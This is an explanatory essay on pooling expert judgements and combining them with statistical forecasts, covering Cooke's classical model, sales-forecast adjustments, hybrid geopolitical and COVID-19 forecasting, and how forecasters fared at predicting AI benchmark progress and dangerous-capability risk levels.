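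Averaging experts' ranges can also produce a badly misleading forecast. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their full probability distributions instead spreads the forecast between 0 and 11, which much better reflects what the panel knows.

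The choice of pooling method matters even to readers who only want a single number. In one elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave 533, while averaging their probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave a number close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the first method's error was typically 1.46 times the second's.

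### When discussion helps and when it hurts

Most obviously, discussion helps experts find out that they are answering different questions. If a panel forecasts whether a model will "meaningfully help a novice", one expert may picture a school leaver and another a biology graduate. Their answers of 5% and 60% may then be compatible, and no formula can correct the misunderstanding afterwards. Discussion also lets experts share evidence. If the expert who said 60% has seen an unpublished trial, the others should move a long way towards 60%, and none of the four formulas would make that adjustment.

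People who see each other's estimates may move closer together without learning anything. Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2011 by asking 144 participants factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, over five rounds. Some participants saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

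In a 2018 study, Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions. Participants answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Averaging just four group answers, from 20 people in total, gave a more accurate result than averaging thousands of individual ones.

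The results may differ because participants in the first experiment saw only numbers, while those in the second could give reasons and question each other's. This supports the emphasis in Delphi and IDEA on exchanging reasons. But both experiments used ordinary people and questions with known answers. An expert who has spent years defending a position on AI risk may be harder to persuade, and members of a panel drawn from one professional circle may know few facts that the others don't.

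A panel should keep its first-round answers. If four experts move from 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% to 15%, 15%, 20% and 25%, a reader who sees only the second round will think the evidence is fairly clear. A reader who also sees the first round and the reasons for each change can judge whether somebody produced a new fact or the dissenter gave in to pressure from the others.

### Cooke's classical model

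Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them.

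The calibration score measures how compatible the actual results are with those percentages. With N seed questions, p for the expected share in each bin and s for the actual share, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the reference distribution for T as chi-squared with three degrees of freedom.

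The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval containing the truth and all the experts' values, and extends it by 10% at each end. With r for the share of this interval that a bin occupies, the score is

information = the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r),

averaged over the seed questions. An expert's weight is calibration × information if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions, then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

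In an invented example with ten seed questions, a cautious expert's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers, and a bold expert's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. The cautious expert's calibration score is 0.83 and the bold expert's is 0.0018. On a scale from 0 to 100, the cautious expert typically answers 20, 50 and 80, and the bold one 40, 50 and 60, which gives them information scores of 0.23 and 1.15. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives the cautious expert about 99% of the weight, even before any cutoff. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that narrow ranges cannot make up for frequent errors.

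The differences on real panels are even larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues could reject the hypothesis of good calibration at the conventional 5% level for about three-quarters of the 530 experts.

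### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 44 of the 45 studies in an early database. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights, and also used Cooke's own scoring formula. A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities that analysts care about seldom become known in time, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

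Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the advantage survives such a test by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights on the others, and predicting the missing one. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split each set of seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of doing at least this well by luck as 0.12%. The correct figure is about 0.47% if the comparisons are independent, but the two from each study are not fully independent.

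Clemen's test does seem biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain why with an example in which one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and a second gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have predicted equally well and deserve equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed result the lower chance.

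Colson and Cooke used 33 newer studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. In the 2020 update by Cooke and colleagues, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

Performance weights beat equal weights when methods are scored by calibration multiplied by information, but they did so by giving much narrower ranges. On new questions, their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights in the 49 studies. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept that trade-off, but a government trying not to underestimate a catastrophe may prefer the wider range.

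The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

Even so, the differences between experts are not all due to luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

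Clemen also asked whether the scheme encourages experts to report their honest beliefs on each question. Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and building a good pooled forecast are different goals. He gave the example of two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 rain forecasts ranging from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. It never rains when the second gives a chance below 50%, and it always rains when the second gives a chance above 50%. This forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke takes this as a warning about ordinary scoring rules, but it could equally be a warning about his own, since most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster.

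Cooke and his collaborators have produced much of the evidence for performance weights, partly because they also collected the data. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argued that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. The published tests provide good support for performance weights when there are plenty of relevant seed questions, but none for weighting experts by seniority or reputation.

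### Seed questions for dangerous capabilities

A good seed question for a forecast of biological uplift might be what percentage of novices finished a harmless laboratory exercise in an unpublished trial, with and without a chatbot. For cyberattacks, it might be how many hours skilled professionals needed for a realistic exercise they had not seen before. To find such questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would answer the real question if cost and practicality were no obstacle, then looking for similar experiments that somebody has run but not published.

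Few such questions exist. Each of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined used 7 to 17 seed questions, but researchers have run few uplift trials. A trial stops being useful as a seed once the experts have read its results, and a trial of an old model may reveal little about which experts understand the next one. Scores on new benchmarks are much easier to get, but they test whether an expert can predict scores. When researchers ask a panel to turn scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, into estimates of risk, the experts already have the scores and must judge what they mean for an attacker.

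Records of real incidents don't supply the missing data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that software vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to identify, which weakens the baseline for measuring uplift. Participants in the workshop behind the paper said that people who know both a risk domain and AI development are rare, so there may be few suitable experts to test.

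If an organiser takes ten seed questions from one trial and the tested model turns out to be unusually capable, all ten answers will be higher than expected, and a well-calibrated expert could miss most of them because of that one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, such dependence led Cooke's score to reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Good seed questions for AI would therefore have to come from different models, tasks and research teams.

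Until those exist, equal weights are easier to defend for a panel on dangerous capabilities. A few seed questions would still help check whether the experts' ranges are far too narrow. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss the truth on four or more of six independent questions only about once in 800 tests. If several panelists did that badly, the organisers would have good reason to widen the panel's ranges before anyone used them in a safety decision.

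## Combining human judgement with statistical forecasts

An organiser often has two forecasts, one from a panel and one from a curve fitted to past data. Suppose the curve predicts that the best model will score 70% on some benchmark by the end of the year, and the panel predicts 80%. There are four common ways to use both forecasts instead of picking one.

### Four methods

Averaging is the simplest. Equal weights give 75% here, and an organiser who trusts the curve more can give it more weight.

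In judgmental adjustment, the experts see the curve's forecast and replace it with a revised figure if they think it is wrong. Many companies forecast their sales this way.

Judgmental bootstrapping replaces an expert with a formula, like Dawes's "models of the judges", fitted to the expert's past forecasts. The method needs dozens of forecasts by the same person on similar questions, and the formula leaves out anything the expert knows beyond its inputs. It would suit someone who rates hundreds of AI systems against the same checklist better than someone judging one new system.

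The fourth method treats judgement as a prior, a starting belief that is then updated with data. Suppose a virologist thinks that 20% of novices would finish a harmless laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help. The analyst might give this opinion the same weight as a trial in which two of ten novices succeeded. If 12 of 40 novices then succeed in a real trial, the updated estimate is (2 + 12)/(10 + 40), or 28%. Giving the opinion the weight of a 100-novice trial would produce (20 + 12)/(100 + 40), or 23%. The analyst has to choose this weight, and the choice affects the estimate most when the real trial is small.

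### How much weight each forecast should get

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) traces the practice of basing weights on past errors to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Suppose a model and an expert are both unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero. Let s1 be the spread (standard deviation) of the model's errors, s2 the spread of the expert's errors, and r the correlation between the two. The combined forecast has the smallest expected squared error when

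weight on the model = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2),

and the expert gets the rest. The table shows the results for a model with a spread of 4 percentage points and an expert with a spread of 6.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the model | Weight on the expert | Combined spread | Spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 23% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
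| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% | 3.9 | 4.8 |

If the errors are independent, adding the less accurate forecaster reduces the spread from 4 to 3.3. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated, and it disappears when the correlation reaches s1/s2, or 0.67. Above that, the expert's weight is negative. If the correlation is 0.8, the expert tends to err in the same direction as the model, but by more, so when the expert's forecast is above the model's, the model's is probably already too high. If the model's forecast is 70% and this expert's is 80%, the formula gives 67.6%, which is lower than both.

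Few organisers would publish that figure, and their caution is justified because they have to estimate the correlation from past errors. With ten past pairs of errors, an estimate of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.41 to 0.78. Even if the spreads were known exactly, the best weight on the model could then be anything from 64% to 119%. Many analysts therefore rule out negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to assuming that the forecasts overlap less than estimated from the data. In the example, ruling out negative weights increases the spread at a correlation of 0.8 only from 3.9 to 4.0.

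*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, recommends either a simple average or weights that ignore the correlation when the history is short. Ignoring the correlation works well in this example. If the true correlation is 0.3, the resulting weights of 69% and 31% give a spread of 3.76, compared with 3.73 for the ideal weights. A simple average is riskier when one forecaster is clearly better, and here it beats the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

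There is also a case for changing the weights over time. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) notes that one forecaster may improve faster than another, and that some models suit particular conditions, such as high inflation. A curve fitted to benchmark scores might likewise deserve less weight as the benchmark nears saturation. But according to the review, structural changes tend to hurt elaborate weighting schemes more than simple averages, so an organiser with little data should change the weights only for a strong reason.

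### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

The largest body of evidence comes from business. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) tried to separate managers' intuition from what a simple statistical model already captured. In all five forecasting situations they studied, combining the model and the manager beat using either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two. This was a 16% gain, which implies that R² rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. As a rule of thumb, they suggested giving the model and the manager 50% weight each.

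The rule assumes that managers make their forecasts independently of the model, but in most companies they see its forecast first and then adjust it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies that worked this way. Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it, and downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones.

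Their working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives separate results for the three manufacturers and the retailer. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustments | Wrong direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34.4% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 28.3% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 50.6% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
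| Retailer, downward | 20.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The medians make the manufacturers' upward adjustments look better than they were, because a few were so badly wrong that they raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%.

The retailer's staff often confused predicting how much customers would buy with deciding how much to stock, which probably explains much of the upward bias. A panel on dangerous capabilities could make the same mistake by raising its estimate to be cautious. It would be better to report an honest probability and let the decision-maker act even if it is low.

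The researchers also tested whether formulas could correct the adjustments, using later forecasts they had set aside. Halving every adjustment, which is equivalent to the 50/50 rule when managers have already seen the model's forecast, reduced the retailer's median error on upward adjustments from 41.8% to 31.1%. But it raised the error on downward adjustments from 19.4% to 23.2%, because many of those were already too small. A formula fitted to thousands of past forecasts, which weighted each kind of adjustment separately, reduced the errors to 21.1% and 11.8%. No panel on AI risk has that many past forecasts to use.

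### When to override a model

Adjusting a model's forecast makes sense when people know something specific that its data leave out. For example, if testers have just replaced a third of a benchmark's questions because they were faulty, the next score will not be comparable with the earlier ones, and a curve drawn through all of them will be misleading. People may also know of news that has not yet affected the data, such as a developer's decision to withhold its next system. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* concludes that people can use context missing from a dataset and tend to be more accurate than quantitative methods when data are sparse.

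*Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared macroeconomic models' forecasts before and after forecasters adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, although there were significant exceptions.

In the experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people also adjusted statistical forecasts when they had no extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random noise. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept making adjustments even while a display showed them that this was making their forecasts worse and costing them money.

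Sales records don't show exactly how many adjustments lacked a good reason, but many probably did. The three manufacturers adjusted 61%, 63% and 92% of their forecasts, and exceptional events are very unlikely to be that common. When making smaller-than-usual upward adjustments, the manufacturers chose the right direction only 55% of the time, and the retailer only 36%. For larger upward adjustments, the манufacturers were right 74% of the time and the retailer 61%, presumably because people make big changes only when they have solid information.

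A ban on small adjustments failed when the researchers simulated it on the later forecasts. It left in place the large upward adjustments, which did the most damage, and removed many small downward ones that were useful.

Better records might help more. Staff at three of the companies could use software to note why they had changed a forecast, but they did this so haphazardly that they could not explain their past adjustments from the notes. An organisation that overrides a statistical forecast should record the original forecast, the new one and the reason for the change. It can then check which kinds of reason have led to more accurate forecasts.

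The companies' bias towards high sales forecasts probably tells us little about which way experts on AI would err. A developer's staff might play down a danger that would delay a launch, while a biosecurity specialist might give too much weight to the danger they have spent a career preventing.

### IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition

After the tournament that produced the superforecasters, IARPA ran another to test whether statistical models could improve a crowd's forecasts. On its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page, IARPA claims a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems, and gives the details behind a gain of that size.

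From April to November 2019, 547 people used SAGE to forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, exchange rates and disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see historical data, the data plus a model's forecast, or an interactive version of the model. SAGE had data and model forecasts for 177 of the questions. A control group of 538 people answered the same questions on a separate platform, without charts or models. SAGE's best method pooled people's forecasts with the models', giving a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a clear series of past data and four on the others.

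On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, SAGE scored 0.3065 and the control group scored 0.3398, a gain of 9.8% for SAGE. Little of this gain came directly from the models. The researchers calculated that applying SAGE's pooling formula to the control group's forecasts alone would have produced 31% of it. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought the total to 97%, and adding the models supplied the last 3%. Because SAGE's pool also included the control group's forecasts, it drew on about twice as many people as the control group did.

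The models may also have helped indirectly, by influencing the forecasts of users who saw them. On questions covered by the strongest model, the pooled forecasts of people who could see a model's output were 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding a model to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Among individuals, only skilled forecasters seemed to benefit. The typical user who saw a model did slightly worse than the typical member of the control group, although the different platforms make that comparison less reliable.

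The clearest benefit of including a model in the pool was that accuracy depended less on the number of people forecasting. It fell less when the researchers deleted some users' forecasts at random. A government with hundreds of questions and few experts might value this more than a small gain in accuracy.

The competition also showed that it is hard to know in advance when to trust a model. Near the end, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict which of the model's forecasts would beat the crowd's. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across questions, the correlation between the best model's scores and those of a strong human pool was only 0.3, so the two often did badly on different questions. This is encouraging for combining them, but the weighting formula uses a different correlation, which depends on the direction of each error as well as its size.

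### Combined forecasts of COVID-19

McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined human and computer forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States in *Chimeric forecasting*. In six monthly surveys from January to June 2021, they asked users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, to predict weekly cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They collected answers from 391 accounts and added forecasts from 46 computer models.

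The combination predicted cases better than the models alone. The best method reduced the average error score, measured in weekly cases, by 8,624, and equal weights reduced it by about 2,800. For deaths, the combination was usually no better than the models alone, and sometimes worse. Weights based on past performance had no consistent advantage over equal weights.

This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge by calling the study "hypothesis-generating". The study covered only six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, all made while the epidemic was generally declining. The average participant had not submitted 71% of their forecasts by the modellers' deadline, so the researchers filled in the gaps. They tried ten ways of doing this, and the 8,624 is the best result.

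Other studies found a similar difference between cases and deaths. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a crowd of researchers and volunteers had an error score 11% lower than that of a pool of models for cases two weeks ahead, but 26% higher for deaths. One likely reason is that deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a model can estimate them from infections that have already happened. Human crowds do not always beat models even on new cases. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites earlier research in which a crowd beat models on two US flu seasons but lost to them on an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease.

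In all six of McAndrew and colleagues' surveys, the crowd's median forecast of cases and the models' were either both too high or both too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. Six results are too few to calculate a reliable correlation, but the people and the models were probably making many of the same mistakes.

### Experts who have already read the scores

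Expert forecasts of dangerous capabilities may have the same errors as a curve fitted to benchmark scores, because the experts rely on those scores too. Experts on panels that estimate the risk of cyberattacks from benchmark results are deliberately shown the scores. If some test questions have leaked into a system's training data, its score will exaggerate its ability, and both the curve and the estimate of any expert who trusts the score will be too high.

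Experts may also copy the model's forecast. Suppose the expert from the earlier example starts with independent errors, reads the model's forecast and moves nine-tenths of the way towards it. The expert's spread falls from 6 to 3.65, which looks like a great improvement, but the correlation with the model's errors is now 0.99. An organiser who treats the two forecasts as independent will calculate a combined spread of 2.7, when the true figure is 3.8, hardly better than the model's 4. The organiser loses little accuracy but becomes far too confident. The same overconfidence results if an expert's "prior" already reflects a trial's results and the analyst then updates it with that trial.

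SAGE's users copied the model much less than that. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, compared people who saw a model's forecast with people who saw only historical data. They treated the second group's answers as what the first group would have believed without the model. On average, people gave 86% weight to their own belief and 14% to the model's forecast. In the example above, moving 14% of the way towards the model's forecast would create a correlation of only about 0.11. Seeing the model's forecast still made people's forecasts more alike, reducing their average variance from 0.073 to 0.052.

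These results may not apply to AI experts. SAGE's users could look for news about an election or a currency, whereas someone forecasting a new system's abilities may have little evidence except its scores. Asking experts for estimates before releasing new results would not remove the influence of scores they have already read.

It may be better to ask experts about things that benchmark scores do not measure. A virologist learns where beginners fail in the laboratory from years of watching them, so errors in that judgement should be largely unrelated to errors in a benchmark. If the forecast organiser instead asks the virologist what a score of 80% implies for the overall risk, the answer will include any error in the score as well as the virologist's own.

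## Forecasts of AI progress whose outcomes are known

Several groups have now scored forecasts of AI progress, which provides more direct evidence about AI than studies of elections, biopsies and sales records. Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI systems would perform on benchmarks, although one widely read scenario overestimated it.

Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an early test in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes his finding that true performance fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts for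 July 2023 were good, with the true score at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

Participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in research publications, according to an analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy.

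### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the fullest comparison of superforecasters with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. They could win prizes for good reasons as well as accuracy.

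By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

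Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple continuation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which would lift a typical forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend.

The mix of questions helped the simple rules, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose much faster than the participants expected.

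The institute gives the probability that each group assigned to each of four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The table also gives the scores those probabilities would receive if each outcome were a yes-or-no question.

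| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Brier, experts | Brier, superforecasters | Log, experts | Log, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.60 |

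Both groups did badly. Guessing 50% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

The size of the experts' lead on the Olympiad question depends on the scoring rule. Their Brier score is only about 12% lower than the superforecasters', because the Brier score cannot exceed 1 and both forecasts were close to that limit. Their logarithmic score is 35% lower, because that rule responds to the ratio between the probabilities, and the experts' 8.6% is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The logarithmic score is more informative here because a planner told of a one in twelve chance would have had more reason to prepare than one told of a one in 43 chance.

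The Olympiad result also owed a lot to luck. Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that the medals were unofficial and that the models sat a computerised approximation of the exam. According to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If the exam had included one more very hard problem, the models could have missed gold. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would then have earned a Brier score of 0.0005 for 2025, although AI systems would have been just as capable.

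It is also unclear how strongly the four outcomes together favour the experts. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would show that the experts' forecasts fit the results about 65 times better than the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amounted to one surprise, the ratio of the average probabilities, 2.5, would be a fairer figure. The true strength of the evidence lies between those figures, probably nearer the lower one.

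### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament's definition of extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on various long-run risks. People who feared AI most were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as people who feared it least. The results therefore give a government no grounds for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. With so few questions, however, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship.

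For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The people who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk, which had earlier seemed to favour the lower figure. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters were ahead only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so their scores may reflect how well they know each other's views more than how well they can predict the future.

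Answers about extreme risks also depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Showing them examples of the odds of rare events lowered their estimates so much that answers to different versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The survey includes the caveat that its participants know AI but, as far as its authors are aware, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

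### A survey of enthusiasts in 2025

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting over a single year. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress to the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Almost three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

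The survey's median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good. The starting scores below include results for o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
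| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The o3 announcement raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% too low, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% too high.

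Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, which suggests reasonable calibration. But the hundred-odd ranges for each benchmark were all tested against the same result, so this is much weaker evidence than the same hit rate over a hundred separate questions.

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI read a few dozen participants' explanations and suggests two causes. Some participants relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The second mistake matters for forecasting dangerous capabilities because published scores also depend on what developers choose to publish.

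Participants also predicted the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models under its 2023 safety framework. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, and both rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk also rose, from medium to high, but the median forecast for that was only 30%. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from the framework in April 2025.

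Epoch AI attributes the low biological forecast mainly to people underestimating how much language models could help non-experts, and cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake. That explanation may be right, but it cannot be confirmed from this question because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution. A forecaster could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still lost points by underestimating the company's caution.

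Forecasts about a developer's own tests can be scored only if someone runs the same tests on newer models and publishes the results. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, included professional forecasters' predictions for the company's tests.

The enthusiasts also gave revenue forecasts that were far too low. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but many participants also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8 times. Only 58% of participants' 80% ranges contained the actual figure. Participants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important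 problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

Here too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### Forecasts for 2026

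The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

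In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score by any AI system on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score predicted for 2030, within a few weeks of the survey closing.

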